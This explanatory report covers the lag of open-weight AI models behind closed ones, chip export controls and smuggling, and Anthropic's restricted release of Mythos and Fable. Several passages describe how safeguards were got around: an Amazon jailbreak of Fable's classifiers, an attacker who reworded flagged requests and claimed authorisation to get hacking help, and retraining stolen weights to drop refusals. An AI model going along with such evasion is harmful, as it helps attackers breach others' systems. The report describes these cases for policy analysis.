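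Other measurements use different methods. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used a different index and looked for the first closed model with an equal or higher score; his *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the result for 3 December. Mozilla compared models by how long the tasks they could complete would take a human. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, did the same for hacking.

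| Measurement | Date | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | April 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Long tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
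| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The estimates agree fairly well for such different methods, and all are far below the years that the cost formula gives for a poor newcomer. The lag seems to be somewhat longer for hacking than for general ability. There is no clear trend, since AISI's figure fell between 2025 and 2026 while Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly. Raschka also calculated the lag on the day each of several models became downloadable, and the results vary widely: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. By 3 December, the lag for K3.1 Pro had grown from 64 days to 93, only because no better open model had come out in the month since.

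Most of these figures may be too low, because developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks the makers of open models probably do this more than the makers of closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions.

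The measured lag also starts when a closed model becomes publicly available, or at least publicly known. Companies use models internally first and hold some back, so an ability can stay with the company that built it for longer than the measured lag. Outsiders may not know about the ability during that extra time and so be unable to prepare.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest tasks

A model three or four months behind in general ability can be much further behind in a particular dangerous one. Before Kimi K3's weights came out, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested its hacking ability (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

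On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent, while the leading American models did significantly better. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome the test measures, but the best American models reached it in about 20 of the 41 tasks. In the 32-step network exercise from AISI's own study, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

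The testers called these results preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards, by contrast, did not stop it from attempting the tasks. Averages can also understate a danger, because a criminal who can run a model repeatedly may need only one success. Kimi K3 finished the whole network exercise in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models finished it in six or seven out of ten.

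In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six. He wrote that the gap was shorter in months than before, but that "the months are denser now". If AI advances faster, a lag of the same number of months means a larger difference in ability.

On one test, the gap at the top nearly closed in four months. Zhipu released another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench and counted 50 complete successes in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, which dates from April. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in the debate over open models, but the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 was an advance. The model completed three of Irregular's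 13 simulated attack scenarios at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The gap of 6 to 7 months that Epoch AI measured in October also refers to GLM-5.3, so the ExploitBench result probably makes the model look closer to the leaders than it is.

### Whether the lag is a law or a choice

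Moonshot's next release shows that a developer can hold back one ability while advancing others. The company published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Raschka ranks it first among open models in general ability. But Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from the training data. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that the company filtered the text used in the middle of training and the later practice tasks, while keeping the model's general programming skills.

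On Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent and a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5 per cent, so the filtered model failed about twice as often. It still did better than its predecessor, The Indian Express reports. Filtering slowed the growth of the ability from one model to the next but did not remove it. Someone with the model's weights and suitable data could probably train some of the missing skill back in.

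Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In Toner's terms, this is a frontier target. It rules out an open model that is better at hacking than any other model, but permits one that equals the best closed model of a few months earlier. The level of capability that Moonshot would be willing to publish therefore rises as the frontier advances.

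The lag has two parts, and only the first is close to predictable. Well-funded rivals can be expected to catch up with the leader fairly quickly. Under the cost formula, a rival with $100 million can match a $500 million model once the cost has halved 2.3 times, which takes about eight months at Ho's best guess. These rivals also train models continually rather than waiting for the leader to finish. Limits on their chip supply could slow them, but several companies in two countries have now come within months of the frontier.

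A rival then has to decide whether to give its model away. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a Meta researcher quoted in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, thinks a few researchers usually make that decision at large companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, and that it "can change next week". He admits that nobody outside the Chinese laboratories really knows why they publish. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Open models are widely used but seem to earn little. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, had open weights. But Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025. A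 company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may at some point want to keep it to itself.

Governments could also influence whether companies publish weights. In autumn 2026 China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, according to The Indian Express. If publishing weights counts as exporting, such rules could make restraint like Moonshot's mandatory. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of some closed frontier models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

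Relying on developers to withhold weights by choice is difficult because the most permissive capable developer determines the lag for everyone. On 3 December, the Chinese model K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If all the Chinese companies had stopped publishing weights, the lag on that date would have grown by no more than 12 weeks. It would have grown by more a few days earlier, because Amazon published Ergo's weights only on 1 December.

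## Controlling the chips

A company can match the leading developer and publish the result only if it has enough computing power. Governments that want to slow such a company have concentrated on its chips because these are physical goods that come from very few suppliers, while training methods and data can cross borders in seconds.

### Where the chips come from

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines from a few specialist companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Tokyo Electron in Japan supplies other essential tools. The chips also need very fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Google and Amazon design their own chips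 but depend on largely the same factories, tools and memory. The United States and a few allies can therefore interrupt the supply at almost any stage.

Analysts compare chips by converting their computing power into equivalents of the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, companies sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s between 2022 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

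A competitive model does not always need an enormous number of chips. Heim and Huang point out in *DeepSeek* that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,000 H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. But American companies were by then building data centres for hundreds of thousands of chips, and a shortage would hurt most at that scale.

### An export control step by step

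Suppose a Malaysian data centre company orders 1,000 H100s. Under the rules in force since 19 November 2026, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) summarise, the order goes through roughly these steps:

1. The seller checks whether the chip is powerful enough to need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, scores chips by "total processing performance". This is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, well above the limit.
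2. The seller checks the destination. H100s for China have needed a licence since 2022. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil joined the list in November because American officials see a high risk that chips sent there will go elsewhere.
3. The seller checks who owns the buyer. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China. Ordering through a foreign subsidiary therefore gives a Chinese company no legal advantage. American-owned buyers in the five countries need no licence if BIS receives monthly reports on the shipments.
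4. The seller asks what the chips are for, including whether the data centre has Chinese customers. A refusal to answer is a warning sign that the seller must resolve. Ignorance is a poor defence, because the law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge.
5. BIS grants or refuses the licence case by case. It considers American security and how well Malaysia enforces its own export controls.
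6. After delivery, the restrictions stay with the chips. If the data centre later wants to rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, it needs new permission. BIS can inspect sites and blacklist companies, and prosecutors can bring charges.

Chip designers have repeatedly built products to fit just under the export limits. The October 2022 rules restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another, so Nvidia slowed that connection on its H100 and sold the result as the H800. Heim and Huang write that the H800 performed much like an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. A year later, BIS replaced the limit on connection speed with one on "performance density", or processing power relative to the chip's area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which was worse for training but still good for running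 finished models.

The limit also changes with politics. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the American government.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and roughly as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

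The researchers estimated this figure in two ways. They added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000, and adjusted the total for exaggeration and undetected smuggling. They also multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each. These methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but the range is still wide because nobody knows whether investigators find a tenth of the smuggling or most of it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

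Much of the trade seems to pass through front companies. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that was sending them on to China. Customs records suggest a similar pattern. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise them.

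Epoch AI's figures imply that smuggling raised China's share of the world's AI computing power from 5–6 per cent to 8–9 per cent. Despite smuggling on this scale, the controls left Chinese developers with far less computing power than their American rivals.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company had the easier option of renting time on chips in other countries. The 2023 rules barred sellers from sending chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly cover a Chinese company that only rented time on them. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

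Chinese rentals are harder to estimate than smuggling. About 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 were available to rent commercially, which sets only a very loose upper limit on those rentals.

The rule of 19 November requires a licence for data centres outside the United States that give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 750 H100s, at 16,000 units each. The limit applies to a single data centre or several that share work, and it covers access through intermediaries. Operators already providing such access must obtain permission by 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

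With 750 chips, DeepSeek would have needed about 2.7 times as long to train V3 as it did with 2,000, and it would not have been able to train a frontier model. A company could perhaps rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected data centres. That would help it run finished models, but the largest training runs need chips that work closely together.

The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently assuming it needed the bill. But BIS now says the 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals.

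Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* adds the same person's estimate that Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around the middle of 2027. The source is anonymous and describes a worst case, and BIS may still grant some licences. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

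Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is also late. Distillation can partly substitute for computing power, and American companies' defences against it had already delayed the model. The new rule could push its release into 2027.

### The measures before Congress

By 5 December 2026 Congress had not passed any of its three main chip bills, but all were close. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes them as follows:

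- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies, then impose the controls on foreign companies.

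A scandal at Nvidia gave the bills momentum. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce*, the White House has signalled support for some of the measures, while European leaders have urged Washington to drop those that affect Dutch and Japanese toolmakers.

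A separate bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines from smuggling cases they help prove. It passed the Senate in May and went to the House, as *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports.

### A nonproliferation programme for AI

Most of these measures are directed at China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want chip controls mainly to stop terrorists and small pariah states, and rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain superpowers. Their nonproliferation programme has three parts:

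- Tracking chips. Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the recipient, and would report every resale. Inspectors would compare the chips on site with the records, and officials would confirm that owners had really scrapped old ones. A chip could also measure how long signals take to travel to and from known landmarks, which is accurate enough to tell which country it is in, and shut down if someone had moved it without permission.
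- Securing weights. Developers would vet staff, restrict access to model weights and share information about threats with governments. The aim is to keep out terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out a superpower's spies would take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.
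- Building in safeguards. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and check the identity of customers who need sensitive abilities. Governments would test these safeguards. Developers would also be presumed partly liable if someone used their models to cause great harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues justify the first part by pointing out that computing power and benchmark performance correlate at more than 95 per cent, and they infer that fewer chips mean less capable adversaries. The correlation is a good reason to expect the best models to come from the biggest clusters, but a terrorist could download an older model instead of using a cluster.

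For this reason Toner would aim chip controls only at frontier targets. The November rule's limit of about 750 H100s is nearly 12 times the 64 chips that Mozilla lists for serving Kimi K3, and smaller models need far fewer. A system that tracked everyone running such models would have to monitor many ordinary businesses and researchers.

Toner and Hendrycks and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. Toner does not reject any of the three parts, and she supports limited measures that delay the spread of an ability while societies prepare. When she presses other advocates of nonproliferation, she often finds that they too want a delay of a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that location checks will not catch every smuggled chip. But their programme has no end date, and its first part becomes more intrusive the longer it is used to hold back the same ability.

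### The case against chip controls

Critics say the controls cost American companies sales and push China to build its own industry. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The company now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, so further limits on chipmaking tools would hurt an ally's largest technology company.

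The American Conservative's *Trump’s Big Bet on Jensen Huang* reports that Huang argued to the Senate that selling inferior chips to China makes the world depend on Nvidia and brings in tax revenue that pays for the American military. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but his point about dependence is serious. If a Chinese developer relies on Nvidia's chips and software, Washington can withhold them later, but it loses that leverage once the developer switches to Huawei.

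Some developers are already switching to Chinese chips, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, which are working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the new restrictions to widen the gap between Chinese and American models in the near term, but that they could make China less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time.

So far, however, Chinese manufacturers are far from replacing the chips that the controls withhold. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory this figure could drop to about 1 per cent by 2028. The Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The controls give Huawei more customers, but they also deny it the tools and memory it needs to supply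 them.

China also seems to want independence whether or not America sells to it. When America lifted its restrictions on the H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. More sales might have slowed China's move to domestic chips but probably would not have prevented it, and Chinese developers would have had more computing power in the meantime.

### How much time the controls buy

The formula for a newcomer's wait also gives a rough estimate of what a chip shortage costs an established developer. If a control leaves a company with 1/k of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and h is again the halving time, the company reaches a given ability later by

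delay = h × log₂(k)

If h is three and a half months, losing half its computing power delays a company by three and a half months, and losing nine-tenths delays it by about a year. If h is eight months, as an older estimate has it, the delays are eight and 27 months. Moonshot's expected delay of six months or more falls within this range. A shortage also leaves fewer chips for experiments, which could lengthen the delay, while distillation or smuggled chips could shorten it.

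The restricted company keeps advancing, so its lag grows only if its share of computing power keeps shrinking. That may happen, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and most of it goes to American companies. But controls take time to work, because a company can keep using the chips it bought before a rule took effect and is held back mainly when it needs a larger cluster.

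Chip controls do not directly delay criminals and other small groups once a model is available to download, but they may make these groups wait longer for the next one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, could fall up to nine months behind the frontier, compared with three to six months in September. If Moonshot alone slowed down, the effect would be smaller, because DeepSeek or Zhipu could publish a better open model first.

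Chip controls that slow the training of a new model may also make its developer more willing to release its weights. According to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, Chinese developers have released weights partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. Once the weights are public, foreign hosting companies with better hardware can run the models instead.

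## Restricting access to a finished model

Once a model has been trained, it is too late for chip controls to prevent its development, but the developer can still limit who uses it. The biggest test of this so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model publicly.

### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, and code that takes advantage of it an exploit. Earlier models could already find many vulnerabilities. Anthropic was more worried that Mythos Preview could build exploits and combine them into a complete attack, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

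Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, tested whether models could turn known vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The researchers had left out some of the browser's other defences, so these were not complete attacks on a real user. But Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

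Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone, which also make it better at repairing software. Anthropic could not easily remove the model's ability to hack while keeping its ability to repair, and it did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block dangerous requests from the public.

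Anthropic therefore offered the model to defenders first, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

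Some security experts think Anthropic exaggerated. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. However, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Both could be right, since Schneier is talking about finding vulnerabilities and most of Epoch AI's benchmarks test the ability to build exploits.

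### How long the advantage was meant to last

Anthropic did not expect to be the only company with this ability for long. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said in April that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months. In June the company expected many rivals to have them within six to 12 months. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor said defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up.

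The first rival came sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the same jump in hacking ability in April, and it was publicly available by June.

Anthropic also shortened the period itself. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it released two products built on one new model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards robust enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that did.

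Fable's most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who tricks them into allowing slightly more than intended still gets nothing dangerous. As a result, the classifiers sometimes block harmless requests from ordinary programmers. With Fable, Anthropic stopped restricting who could use its most capable model and instead limited what most people could do with it.

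### The American government's restrictions

The Trump administration became interested in April, after large companies with early access warned officials that Mythos could endanger critical infrastructure. The White House reportedly delayed wider access to the model, partly because computing power was scarce (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026, *The Next Mythos Moments*). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily show new models to the government before release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences for AI models.

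Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict a model that was already on sale. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe the order as a ban on worldwide access, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

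The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials. The researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it asked to write the exploit succeeded, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order withdrew a product worldwide over something that anyone could do with a free, downloadable model. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but outsiders can repeat the comparison.

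The company trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Around 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to give government testers earlier access to important new models and to report malicious activity.

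OpenAI's case was different. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied but said it would have preferred a different kind of release. The limits ended around 8 July, though some accounts wrongly say the end of June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", on the grounds that the company had never needed permission.

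OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to the Hindustan Times article *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The law is also unsettled. Reddie points out that export controls are designed for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. The weights of Anthropic's models stay in the United States, and foreign customers only send questions and receive answers. If that counts as an export, the Commerce Department can decide which foreigners may use any American closed model, but it would have no such control over a Chinese model that people can download.

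### Theft of the weights

A company that withholds a model still has to keep other people from stealing it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues define five levels of security by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The routine operations of the most capable states.
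5. Those states' highest-priority operations.

The level a company needs depends on whom it wants to keep out. Protection at the third level might keep Mythos from a ransomware gang but not from a foreign intelligence service that made stealing it a priority. If such a service stole the model, criminals would not necessarily get it, because a government might prefer to keep it secret and use it.

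Theft would remove most of the difference between Fable and Mythos. The two share one underlying model, and the classifiers are separate systems that run alongside it. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without them. The model would still have the refusals Anthropic trained into it, but the thief could retrain it to drop them.

According to Just Security, a group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. This was less serious than losing the weights, because a developer can cut off an unauthorised user but cannot recall a stolen file. It does show a weakness of sharing a restricted model with defenders. Each added organisation helps get more software repaired, but its employees and suppliers also give intruders more places to try. By June, about 200 organisations had access or were about to receive it.

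### Distillation and Kimi K3

Outsiders can't distill a model that is kept private, because they have no answers to train on. When a developer releases a model with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable, outsiders can still train on the kinds of answers that the safeguards don't block.

Anthropic had already accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of copying its Claude models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* explains how test results could support his accusation. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but was much weaker at building exploits. Fable's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so training data taken from its answers would contain many examples of good programming but few of exploits.

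The explanation is plausible, but there are several reasons to doubt that distillation accounts for much of Kimi K3:

- The usual lag predicts the same result. Open-weight models were already four to seven months behind in hacking, and the leading closed models had made their big jump only three months before Kimi K3 appeared.
- Moonshot had little time. Fable was on sale for three days in June and then again from 1 July, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that same month. Fable's answers could have improved the last stages of training, but they came too late for most of the pre-training.
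- Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls cover. If so, extra computing power could explain some of the model's strength.

In August, another Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which makes it harder to believe that blocking answers about hacking keeps the skill from spreading. Zhipu may have got past an American model's safeguards to copy exploits, but it may not have needed to copy any. Mythos Preview became good at hacking as a side effect of becoming good at programming, and the same could happen to a rival that copies or develops general programming skill.

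Distillation probably does help Chinese developers keep up, and American defences against it had already delayed Zhipu's next flagship model. In an essay on competition with China, Anthropic argues that stopping both distillation and evasion of chip controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, several times the present gap. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a policy, and its estimate depends on the government being able to close both routes. Just Security expects limits on Mythos to slow the spread of its abilities but not prevent it.

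### What defenders did with the time

Companies used Mythos Preview effectively to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic's first progress update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches (corrections that users install) as usual.

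Fixes to open-source software, which companies everywhere build on, came much more slowly. Volunteers maintain much of it, and each report has to go through several stages. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 as serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of those, confirming that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

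Mistakes had become easy to find, but people still had to check and fix them. Serious vulnerabilities took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The company said its figures were early, because the usual deadline for publishing a vulnerability is 90 days after discovery. It also said it had probably missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them.

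The deadline explains less of the shortfall in fixes as time passes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported vulnerabilities in early June. Five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings in total but listed only 202 as fixed in its public ledger. Unannounced fixes could make the true number higher, and the ledger probably omits most repairs partners made to their own code. But the low count suggests that a shortage of people held volunteer projects back more than a shortage of time did.

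Writing a patch also isn't enough if users are slow to install it, because a published patch shows attackers where the mistake was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed vulnerability into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks. If attackers have a similar model, a hospital that updates its computers once a month could be in more danger just after a patch is released than before.

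### Whether open models made the restrictions pointless

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) argues that governments should spend less effort on restricting frontier models and more on securing computer systems. He wants governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and calls trying to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle".

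Uren's best evidence concerns ordinary hacking. A young man in Ethiopia used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, even though he was careless enough to edit his own CV on a computer he was using for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten of his requests. When a model flagged a request, he reworded it and repeated that he had permission to test the systems. Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, running on his own machine.

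The case also shows why safeguards based only on the content of requests will always be unreliable. A criminal and a hired security tester may make exactly the same request, but only the tester has permission from the target system's owner. Checking who the customer is can help. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who must apply and qualify before it relaxes the blocking. Criminals can still lie in their applications or use an open model, which requires no application.

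But most of Uren's examples involve abilities well below those of Mythos. An evaluation he cites found that Kimi 2.5 was competitive at structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos. When Uren wrote in June, the best open models were still far behind in that ability. His claim was much stronger by August, when GLM-5.3 appeared.

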